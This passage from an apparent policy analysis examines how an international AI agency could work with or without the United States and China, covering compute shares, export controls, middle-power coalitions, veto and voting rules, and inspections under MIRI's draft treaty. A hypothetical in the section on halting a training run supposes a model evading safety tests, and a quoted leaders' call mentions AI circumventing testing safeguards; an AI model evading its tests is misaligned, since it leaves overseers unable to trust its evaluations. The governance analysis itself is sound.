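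Altman and Amodei were both scheduled to brief the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. Roytburg said they would ask the UN for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted, and OpenAI said Altman would talk about the importance of international cooperation. Their companies then signed the Paris declaration, but the US government did not.

This support matters because an AI agency would mostly regulate companies like theirs. If the leading firms had asked for an agency, opponents would find it harder to say that it was being forced on an unwilling industry. But the companies cannot ratify a treaty, and asking for cooperation is easier than accepting an order to stop a training run. Their influence with this administration is also doubtful, since Trump singled out Amodei when he warned the companies about his powers over them.

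### Whether a veto would satisfy China

China looks more like the reservationists. It votes for UN bodies on AI, has joined an organization and asks for coordination with its main rival. Its condition is that other countries respect its sovereignty. A veto over an agency's decisions would meet much of that condition. China also has no equivalent of the Senate fight, since its legislature approved the WAICO agreement in less than four months.

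But China has so far joined bodies that require little of it. WAICO will not inspect Chinese laboratories, and the UN panel only assesses evidence. An AI agency with inspectors would require much more. If Chinese leaders feel about their data centres as Soviet leaders felt about their atomic plants in 1946, they would object to the inspections themselves, and a veto over the agency's later decisions would not persuade them to join.

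## What an AI agency could do without the United States or China

The League needed the United States mainly to help it restrain other countries, by joining trade sanctions and tolerating blockades. Without American help, League members could still act against an aggressor, though less effectively. An AI agency would need the United States and China because most of the developers it would want to check are there. If neither country joined, an agency that limited the training of AI models would cover little of that training.

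So the absence of the United States or China could damage an AI agency more than American absence damaged the League. But governments might also ask an agency to do things other than limit training, and some of these depend on public information or access to a large market, which other countries can supply.

### Where the compute and the models are

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The estimate is based on customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself.

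These figures show where chips went, not who owns or uses them. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership does not reliably show who uses the chips either, because most frontier developers rent theirs.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

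The 18 per cent of world computing power outside the United States and China is about 3 million H100-equivalents, based on the total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026). This would be enough for several frontier training runs, but it is spread over many countries and owners. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects China to have about 15 per cent of world computing power by 2031, Europe 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent. The United States and China would still have 84 per cent between them.

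American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). By March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. A count of notable models gives minor and major models the same weight and omits models that companies keep private. According to a chart by Poleg, the two countries account for nearly all frontier models in Epoch AI's database when measured by training compute.

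Chinese developers came that close with about a seventh of America's compute, so a country's share of chips is a poor measure of how good its models are.

### What other countries control

The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. The mirrors in these machines come only from the German company Zeiss. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although it began production at new American plants in 2025, as Stanford HAI notes. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

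The European Union has a market of about 450 million people, and its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based. Governments also have legal authority over the data centres in their territory, including those that American companies own.

But neither hosting part of the supply chain nor being home to companies in it is enough to give a government control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the activities of companies with headquarters in a country and the production that takes place there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four on its territory.

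### How far American export rules reach

The United States can use its foreign direct product rule to restrict the export of goods made in other countries with American technology or software, which includes much of what the chip industry makes. ASML buys the light sources for its most advanced machines from its own subsidiary in San Diego, and the chips inside the machines come from American designers using American software.

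Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, used interviews with former American and Dutch officials in *Challenges to Chokepoints* to test whether ASML gave the Dutch government any leverage. The paper covers the negotiations of 2022 to 2024 over an older type of ASML machine that China was buying in large numbers.

In January 2023 the Dutch agreed to limit these sales, and in June they imposed controls on the most advanced models. That October the United States extended its own licensing rules to less advanced models, even those with almost no American parts. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, and the American rule then no longer applied. In December the United States went further and used the foreign direct product rule.

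The Dutch got some of what they wanted. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, partly to persuade the Dutch, and ASML kept shipping machines to China until January 2024. But none of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting to use the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table". They held back mostly because the Biden administration valued its alliances.

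Dylan concludes that a middle power, meaning a country with real influence but less than the United States or China, needs three things to use such a position:

- The leading power cannot easily replace what it supplies.
- Losing the supply would hurt the leading power more than it hurt the supplier.
- The supplier can withstand retaliation for long enough.

The Netherlands met only the first condition. Cutting off American customers would have wrecked ASML's business, and the United States could have retaliated through finance or defence. Because the Dutch never tried a cut-off, the case is better evidence of what they were willing to risk than of what a cut-off would achieve. If Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands acted together, they could hurt the American AI industry badly. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so the third condition would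 be even harder for them to meet than for the Dutch.

American control also extends to finished models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its GPT-5.6 model. The government later lifted both restrictions.

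### What each function needs

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) cites a survey that found 47 proposals for AI agencies by 2023, with functions ranging from scientific assessment to the enforcement of restrictions. The table compares what agencies with different members could do across five functions. The compute figures are upper limits because they assume that every other country joins.

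| Function | With neither country | With one of them | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Works for published research and released models | Could add one country's unreleased models | Could add nearly all frontier models |
| Technical standards | Work for products sold in members' markets | Work in a much larger market | One standard could apply almost everywhere |
| Incident reporting | Covers incidents in members' countries and companies that sell there | Adds one country's laboratories | Covers nearly all frontier developers |
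| Inspection of data centres | Up to 18% of compute | Up to 90% with the United States, 28% with China | Nearly all compute, apart from hidden chips |
| Limits on training | Do not work at the frontier | Work partly with the United States, not with China alone | Could work if each can check the other |

**Scientific assessment** needs the least cooperation. Scientists from any country can read published research, test models that companies sell and examine those whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download. The UN's panel can do this even though the United States voted against the panel. Outsiders can't examine a model that a company has trained but not released unless the company allows it or its government orders the company to. At the UN in September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a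 handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

**Technical standards** can spread through trade. A European committee is writing standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, and more than 300 experts from 24 countries attended its meeting in Norway in May 2025 (CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*). An American developer that wants European customers has a reason to follow these standards even if the US government opposes them. The developer may also follow them in the United States if building one product is cheaper than building two.

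Earlier plans assumed greater involvement by the United States. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared three groups that might set standards for frontier AI, all of which included the United States: the signatories of that year's Seoul declaration, those signatories plus China, and all countries.

**Incident reporting** works well for harm that people can see. If an AI system shuts down a hospital in Madrid, the Spanish government will hear about it. Members could also require any company that sells to their citizens to report serious incidents elsewhere. But the leaders who signed the September call were worried about AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards", in the words of the text from the President of the Republic of Finland. When that happens inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, only the developer may know. A company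 that fears losing customers could keep quiet, and a foreign agency could not inspect its records.

**Inspection of data centres** depends on which country they are in. A member state can make inspection a condition of operating a data centre in its territory, even one with an American owner, although the owner might then move its most sensitive work to the United States. American membership would open far more compute to inspection than Chinese membership would.

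Inspectors would first need to find the chips. Governments are considering methods that let regulators check a chip's location, which *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses as a way to catch smugglers. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to very unequal inspection. An American company is about to build far more capable AI, China threatens war, and the two governments agree that China may check that American development is going slowly. Most of the monitoring falls on the United States because most of the chips are there. Such a treaty would be hard to get through the Senate, but the scenario shows that both countries could join an agreement without accepting the same duties.

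### Why limits on training are the hardest

A training limit has to cover both whoever is ahead and whoever would take the lead if they stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China. In a July 2026 letter described by Fortune (2026), laboratory staff asked for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A Fudan University discussion of Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause likewise concludes that the pause would need both American and Chinese laboratories.

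The most detailed plan starts with the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the two countries would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and tracks AI chips to enforce the limit.

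Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary*, members would monitor any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations and ban any above 10²⁴, which is far less than current frontier models need. The treaty would cover any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. At a typical efficiency of 40 per cent, 16 H100s perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take roughly 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban. A developer who wanted to break the ban sooner would therefore need a cluster large enough for the treaty to cover.

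The United States and its allies could do part of this without China's consent by withholding chips. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if China can't buy foreign memory. Withholding chips would limit how much compute Chinese developers have for training but not what they learn to do with it, and the small gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 suggests that they have learned a lot. China has no comparable way to limit American training.

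### One rule and how a developer could avoid it

Suppose twenty countries found an agency without the United States or China. Its first rule forbids anyone to train a very large model until inspectors have reviewed the developer's safety plan. A company in Toronto doesn't want to wait. It rents a data centre in Ohio over the internet, trains the model there under American law and sells access to customers in Berlin and Singapore.

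The members can respond by applying the rule to sales as well as training. No company may then sell a large model in a member country unless it followed the rule, wherever it did the training. (The Canadian government could also forbid its own companies to evade the rule abroad, in which case the company might move to Ohio too.)

The developer now has to weigh the cost of waiting for the review against the cost of leaving the members' markets. Suppose it expects to sell $50 billion of AI services next year, and waiting would cost it $12 billion in lost sales worldwide. If members account for a fifth of its sales, leaving their markets costs $10 billion, so it leaves. If they account for 30 per cent, leaving costs $15 billion, so it waits for the inspectors. It could also keep some of those sales by offering members an older or smaller model that the rule doesn't cover, so members might need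 to account for a good deal more of its sales than the first calculation implies before it would wait.

Blocking sales has no effect on a developer that gives its weights away, as many Chinese companies do. It also does not protect members from people elsewhere who misuse a model. Someone outside the member countries could use it to attack a hospital's computers in Berlin even if nobody in Germany had bought access.

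Leakage matters most when the danger comes from building a model or from its use anywhere in the world, and much less for a rule about how hospitals, employers or police in member countries use AI, because those users are inside members' borders and subject to their laws.

### Middle powers acting first

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation that other middle powers increasingly see they need. That need is easy to understand, because these countries face many of the dangers of frontier AI and learned in June 2026 that the United States could cut off their access to it without warning.

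A coalition could begin by testing models, writing standards and sharing incident reports, none of which requires the United States or China. It could also practise inspection on its own data centres. If a later American president or the Chinese government wanted to join, the coalition would already have trained inspectors and a working organization.

More ambitious proposals would use economic pressure to get countries to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the states that control the chip supply chain. They would withhold the most advanced chips from any country that became a "compute haven", a place where developers could escape regulation.

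This could work well against a small country that wanted to attract data centres with loose rules. It would be much harder to use against the United States, which the plan includes among the suppliers and whose export rules already cover much of the supply chain.

A second kind of treaty would rely mainly on trade restrictions and could start without either superpower. One design for a treaty against superintelligence would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside the treaty and stop buying AI services from them. Penalties would increase with each dangerous step a country took, from tighter export controls to sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right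 of self-defence.

Supporters of such an agency expect the United States and China to face more pressure to join as the coalition grows. Each might also see an advantage in joining before the other, because a superpower that stayed out alone would face all the members together.

The population condition would be hard to meet. The 20 countries that signed the September call, which asked for much less, have about 500 million people, or roughly 6 per cent of the world's population. The coalition would need India or several other very populous countries.

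In Article 16 of the Covenant, League members made a similar promise to cut off trade, but they still left oil out of their sanctions on Italy. A government that had promised to cut its trade with the United States would face far more pressure to make an exception.

### The case against going first

Import restrictions would hurt members first, because a coalition without the United States or China would give up the best models available. Other countries can't easily build replacements. Five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and according to Brookings, no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching this.

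*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. A country that followed this advice would depend more on foreign models and find a boycott more painful each year. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says that AI may widen the gap between middle powers and great ones. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) warns that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen smaller countries' dependence. If these forecasts are right, middle powers have more leverage now than they will have later, which is a reason to use it soon but also to doubt that it is enough.

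Washington could also break up a coalition by pressuring its members one at a time. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) reports that a State Department draft letter to its AI partners would exclude countries from an American-led group if they also joined China's. That is a mild example. A coalition that refused to buy American AI could expect much harsher pressure, and many of its likely members rely on American troops.

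The treaty against superintelligence also has a timing problem. A leader who believed that superintelligence was two to five years away and would bring lasting dominance might accept almost any economic loss to get it first. The coalition would then have to give up or turn to its claim of self-defence, which would mean threatening a nuclear-armed country.

These objections are much stronger against a boycott than against joint testing, standards and incident reports. A coalition that did only those three things would require its members to give up very little, and the United States would have less reason to punish them. Winter-Levy thinks a position in the chip supply chain would be useful to a middle power in almost any future, but the uses described are modest, mainly keeping access to American models and making Washington reluctant to cut a country off. Persuading Washington or Beijing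 to accept a limit on training would take far more leverage.

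## Voting rules that could bring both countries into an AI agency

Many proposals for an AI agency describe what it would do but not how its members would vote. The main exception is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, under which either the United States or China could block almost any decision, including a surprise inspection of its own data centres. This veto would make it easier for both countries to join, but it would also give the agency the least power over the two members with the most to inspect.

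### What the proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition governed by an Executive Council. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and others could join later. It would act only by consensus, and each member could also veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. Other countries in the coalition could request inspections and recommend amendments but could not vote on either. MIRI argues that this arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and allows the agreement to be changed quickly.

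A challenge inspection, a visit to a site where a government suspects a violation, also needs consensus. Once the Council approves one, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The host and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. These limits would reassure a nervous government, but the United States and China would hardly need them while each could veto every visit.

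*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organization Forethought, proposes that a group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and ban frontier training anywhere else. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A few democracies would found the project, with votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. Under a simple-majority rule, the United States could pass any decision alone as well as veto it. Forethought argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day.

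The model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. A companion study, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, leaves membership and voting shares to future work, so the 52 per cent is one of many possible suggestions. That share might appeal to Washington, but China would not be a founder and would be banned from training its own frontier AI.

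In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organization would judge whether that regulation met international standards. Members could refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries. The paper suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, whichever those are at the time. It does not choose a voting rule, but it also lists weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states more say, since "without such influence, these actors may not participate in the regime at all".

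Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making one secure facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They give no voting rule and deliberately set aside whether governments would agree to the plan. The missing voting rule is a large gap, because whoever controlled the board would control the most advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and leaves the agency that would enforce it to later negotiation.

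*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) proposes that an assembly of states write the treaty. The United States, China and other powerful countries would have more decision-making power in the assembly than the others, but Guerreschi gives no figures. An earlier version of the plan, *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need for AI?*, would make the charter binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it. If 40 states took part, 26 could start the agency without the United States or China, much as the League started without the United States.

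*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would give governments a veto over basic ethical standards and suggests leaving enforcement to member states. It does not specify whether one government alone could use the veto.

Two other plans are more useful here for their aims than for any voting rule. *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, calls for international institutions that do not collapse under geopolitical rivalry. A voting rule could hurt such institutions, because a government that keeps losing votes may leave, and a government that blocks everything may drive the others out. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* outlines a council to make key political decisions and a separate agency to set standards and monitor compliance. A treaty could then give the great powers a veto in the council but not over routine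 monitoring.

### What each device would protect against

A government might fear joining for four reasons, and no single mechanism addresses all of them. Other members could outvote it, the treaty could commit it before any vote, inspectors could learn its secrets, or a rival could gain from its restraint.

| Device | Fear it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over all decisions | Losing votes, including votes on inspections | The holder can stop any check on itself that needs a vote |
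| Veto over enforcement only | Punishment by a majority | A proven violation may have no consequences |
| Weighted votes with a blocking minority | Losing votes | Members have to agree on the weights and keep revising them |
| Reserved board seats | Decisions in the holder's absence | Fewer seats for other countries, and the holder can still lose |
| Entry into force only after both powers ratify | A rival's gain from staying outside | Either power can keep the agency from starting |
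| Right to opt out of a standard | Commitment in advance to future rules | Developers can move to wherever the standard doesn't apply |
| Easy withdrawal | A bad bargain with no way out | Other members can't rely on anyone's promises for long |

**A veto over all decisions** would let a country block new orders, but not the duties written into the treaty itself. Under MIRI's draft, no one may start a training run above the monitoring threshold until on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who also check the training code, have approved it in writing. The United States could not use its Council veto to keep the Chinese inspectors out.

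**A veto over enforcement only** would let a majority send inspectors and hear their findings, while the United States or China could still block sanctions. Gromyko offered roughly this division in 1946. But inspection and enforcement can be hard to separate. If inspectors tell a company to switch off its chips during a visit, the order could count as either. At San Francisco the sponsoring powers kept a veto over how disputed decisions were classified, so an AI treaty would do better to list which decisions count as inspection and which as enforcement.

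**Weighted votes** can create a veto without naming any country, which other members may find easier to accept. But the choice of weights determines which countries get a veto. Trager and colleagues give economic output as a possible basis. Weights based on compute would favour the United States. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so it probably couldn't block anything alone.

**Reserved seats** let a country hear the evidence and argue its case. They do nothing for it once it has lost the vote.

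**An entry-into-force condition** is the best answer to the fear that a rival will gain an advantage, because neither country has to stop before the other does. But an unwilling country can delay the agreement for everyone else, as with the test-ban treaty. Negotiators could reduce this risk by applying the condition only to limits on training, so that standards and incident reporting could start earlier.

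**An opt-out** works well for some rules and badly for others. Suppose the agency requires developers to report large training runs, and the United States rejects the standard within the 90 days that the treaty allows. The other members lose some information but can still apply the rule themselves. If the standard instead limited training, an American opt-out would remove most of its effect. An import ban of the kind Trager and colleagues propose would make opting out more expensive.

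**Easy withdrawal** reassures a government that it can undo a mistake. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and MIRI's draft requires 12 months. During those months the departing country must also give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. For the United States, that would mean dismantling most of its AI industry. MIRI has a good reason for this, since a country could otherwise leave just as its developers came close to superintelligence. Yet a government with doubts about the agreement would then have to settle all of them before joining. (MIRI also mentions a harsher option that it left out, switches with which each country could permanently shut off the other's chips.)

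### A request to inspect a data centre in Texas

Suppose an agency has a board of 15 members, including the United States and China. China has evidence that a company in Texas is training a larger model than the treaty allows, and it asks the board to send inspectors. Fourteen members vote yes and the United States votes no. A month later the United States makes the same request about a data centre in Guizhou, China, and China casts the only vote against.

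Weighted voting can be tested on a hypothetical agency in which the United States has 30 of the 100 votes, China has 18 and each of the 13 other members has 4. Approving an inspection takes 75 votes.

| Rule for approving an inspection | Yes votes needed | Texas | Guizhou | Allies the target would need to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 of 15 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 7 |
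| Veto over all decisions | 8 of 15, with neither power opposed | Blocked | Blocked | None |
| Veto over enforcement only | 8 of 15 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 7 |
| The two countries in the dispute don't vote | 7 of 13 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 7 |
| Weighted votes | 75 of 100 | Blocked, 70–30 | Goes ahead, 82–18 | None for the United States, 2 for China |
| Two-member council acting by consensus | 2 of 2 | Blocked, 1–1 | Blocked, 1–1 | None |

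China would probably reject the weighted rule as it stands. Raising the requirement from 75 votes to 83 would let China block an inspection alone. But it would also let any five of the 13 smaller members block one together, down from seven.

Reserved seats and an entry-into-force condition make no difference to these results. They ensure that both countries take part, but the board still decides by eight votes. An opt-out would protect the Texas site only if the United States had rejected the inspection rule before China made its request. Withdrawal would come too late. It requires 90 days' notice, while an inspection requires only 24 hours', so the inspectors could finish long before the United States was free of the treaty.

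Under a simple majority, the United States and China would each need seven allies to protect themselves, but the United States had just one in the February 2026 vote on the UN's scientific panel. Under a full veto, the United States could shield about seven times as much compute as China could. The United States therefore has more to lose than China from majority voting and more to gain from a veto, so it is odd that its present government has shown so little interest in the terms.

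The certification scheme would avoid the Texas vote. American regulators would inspect the data centre, and China could ask the board only whether the United States still deserved its certificate. Trager and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected international inspection of leading companies to spread those companies' technical secrets. The scheme removes the fear of inspectors but increases the fear of losing votes, because one lost vote could shut every American developer out of members' markets.

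### An order to halt a training run

Suppose the Texas company has permission for its training run, but with ten days of training left, the agency's staff find signs that the model is evading safety tests.

If the board has to approve a halt, the United States may not need its veto, because it can ask for better evidence or for a few days to consult the company. The dispute procedure in MIRI's draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify. Two rounds of clarification would use up the ten days, and the company would finish its model before the board voted.

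A treaty could instead let the agency's director stop the run immediately for 30 days, giving inspectors time to study the model. The board would have to approve any extension. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for urgent changes to its training limits. If the United States vetoed an extension, training would resume after day 30 and finish on day 40. If idle chips cost the company $5 million a day, the pause would cost it $150 million, a large loss for a false alarm but not enough to ruin a leading developer.

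Suppose, however, that the halt lasts until the board votes to lift it. The United States cannot use its veto to end the halt, and China can use its own to keep the run stopped for as long as it likes. Chinese developers could catch up in the meantime. With the roles reversed, the United States could do the same to a company in Guizhou. Neither government is likely to sign a treaty that gives its rival this power.

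A veto protects the default, meaning whatever happens when the members fail to agree. It helps the developer if the chips keep running by default, and helps whoever wants them stopped if they stop by default. The voting rules therefore have to set the default as well as who has a veto.

MIRI's draft uses both defaults. Either country's inspectors can prevent a monitored training run by withholding approval before it starts. Once the run has started, the technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, but each Council member can veto its decisions, so the United States could apparently cancel a pause on an American run. China would therefore have more power over that run before it started than after, although some of the best evidence of danger would appear only during training.

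### The case for a veto

Supporters of a veto can argue that without one, no agency will cover American and Chinese training at all. MIRI wants much stricter limits than either government has considered, but would still give both countries a veto. It expects powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

An agency in which both countries had vetoes could still keep a register of chips, monitor declared data centres and collect incident reports, since none of these needs a fresh vote once the treaty is in force. Neither country would have to give up its own intelligence-gathering. MIRI's draft encourages both to keep checking independently and gives them everything the technical body learns.

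Using a veto can also hurt the country that uses it. If 14 governments want to inspect a building in Texas and the American government refuses, the others will suspect it of hiding a violation, and China can refuse the next visit to Guizhou or leave the agreement. This should restrain both countries if they want the agreement to last, but it would do less to restrain one that thinks it is about to win the AI race. In 1931, for example, public condemnation did not get Japan to withdraw its troops from Manchuria.

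A veto can also stop real abuses, such as a government demanding one inspection after another to slow down a competitor or find out how it trains its models. Trager and colleagues expect some states to try this, and mention that some believe states have used the IAEA this way. But a yearly cap on visits, a list of inspectors acceptable to both sides and a ban on taking data off the site would all reduce the problem without letting the host refuse every visit.

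### The case against it

If the United States and China could each refuse to be inspected, the agency could force inspections only on countries that do very little frontier training.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker than it looks. As Trager and colleagues point out, the nuclear powers had a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. The United States and China may share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, but each would also want the agency to check the other.

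Other countries have their own reason to worry about a two-member council, because the United States and China could agree to loosen the rules where it suited both of them and apply the rest to everyone else. MIRI's draft allows exceptions to its training limit for activities that the technical body considers safe, and only Council members can veto them. Other countries would have to hope that the two members distrusted each other enough not to make such a deal.

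A veto over inspections could also make a conflict more dangerous. MIRI's draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. If the United States vetoed the visit to Texas, China would still have the right to act on its suspicions but would have lost the peaceful way to check them.

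The case against a veto is much weaker for sanctions than for inspections. No majority could safely punish the United States or China against its will, even if the treaty allowed it, so an agency would lose little real power by allowing a veto over sanctions. A veto over inspections would deprive other governments of information they need to decide how worried to be and how to respond. If the founders have to offer a veto, they should offer one over sanctions and strongly resist one over inspections. Neither government has indicated that it would accept those terms.

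### Inspections that need no vote

A treaty could set the terms of inspections in advance, so that no inspection would need a board vote that a country could veto. The United States and China might each have to allow the other 20 inspections a year, at any large data centre, on 24 hours' notice. China could then choose to inspect a site in Texas, for example, without the board having to meet.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members some protection from challenge inspections, but less than a veto would, because stopping one takes three-quarters of the Executive Council. On a 15-member board that would be 12 votes, so the United States would need 11 allies to block an inspection of the Texas site, which it could do alone with a full veto.

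In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted continuous monitoring of former missile production sites on their own territory. Inspectors could weigh and scan the vehicles that left, but they could not enter the sites or the vehicles. An AI agency would probably need more access than that. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues about what a data centre is doing, but MIRI thinks that real assurance would require some combination of cameras, controls on the chips and people inside the building, where the company's most valuable secrets would also be.

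Fixed inspections would also revive the objection to Article 10, because members would again be bound before any vote. A senator could fairly ask why a promise made now should let Chinese officials into an American data centre ten years later, whatever Congress and the president thought by then.

There are good answers to that senator. Article 10 covered any attack on any member, and nobody could estimate what it would require. Accepting 20 visits a year is a definite obligation, and the United States would get 20 in return. The Senate could study the rules before voting and ask for an expiry date or lighter treatment of military sites, a possibility already included in MIRI's draft. It could not copy Lodge's reservation and have Congress approve each case, because that would restore the veto in a slower form.

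Other parts of MIRI's draft come much closer to Article 10. Members promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the agreement. They also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. Taken literally, this second promise would commit the United States in advance not to retaliate if China destroyed an American data centre under the treaty's conditions. The Council could review the attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, China could probably block a finding against itself. An American veto would not help, because none of these steps would need American consent. Negotiators could drop these promises and keep the inspections. The Senate could then vote on accepting 20 visits a year without also deciding how the country would respond to an attack.
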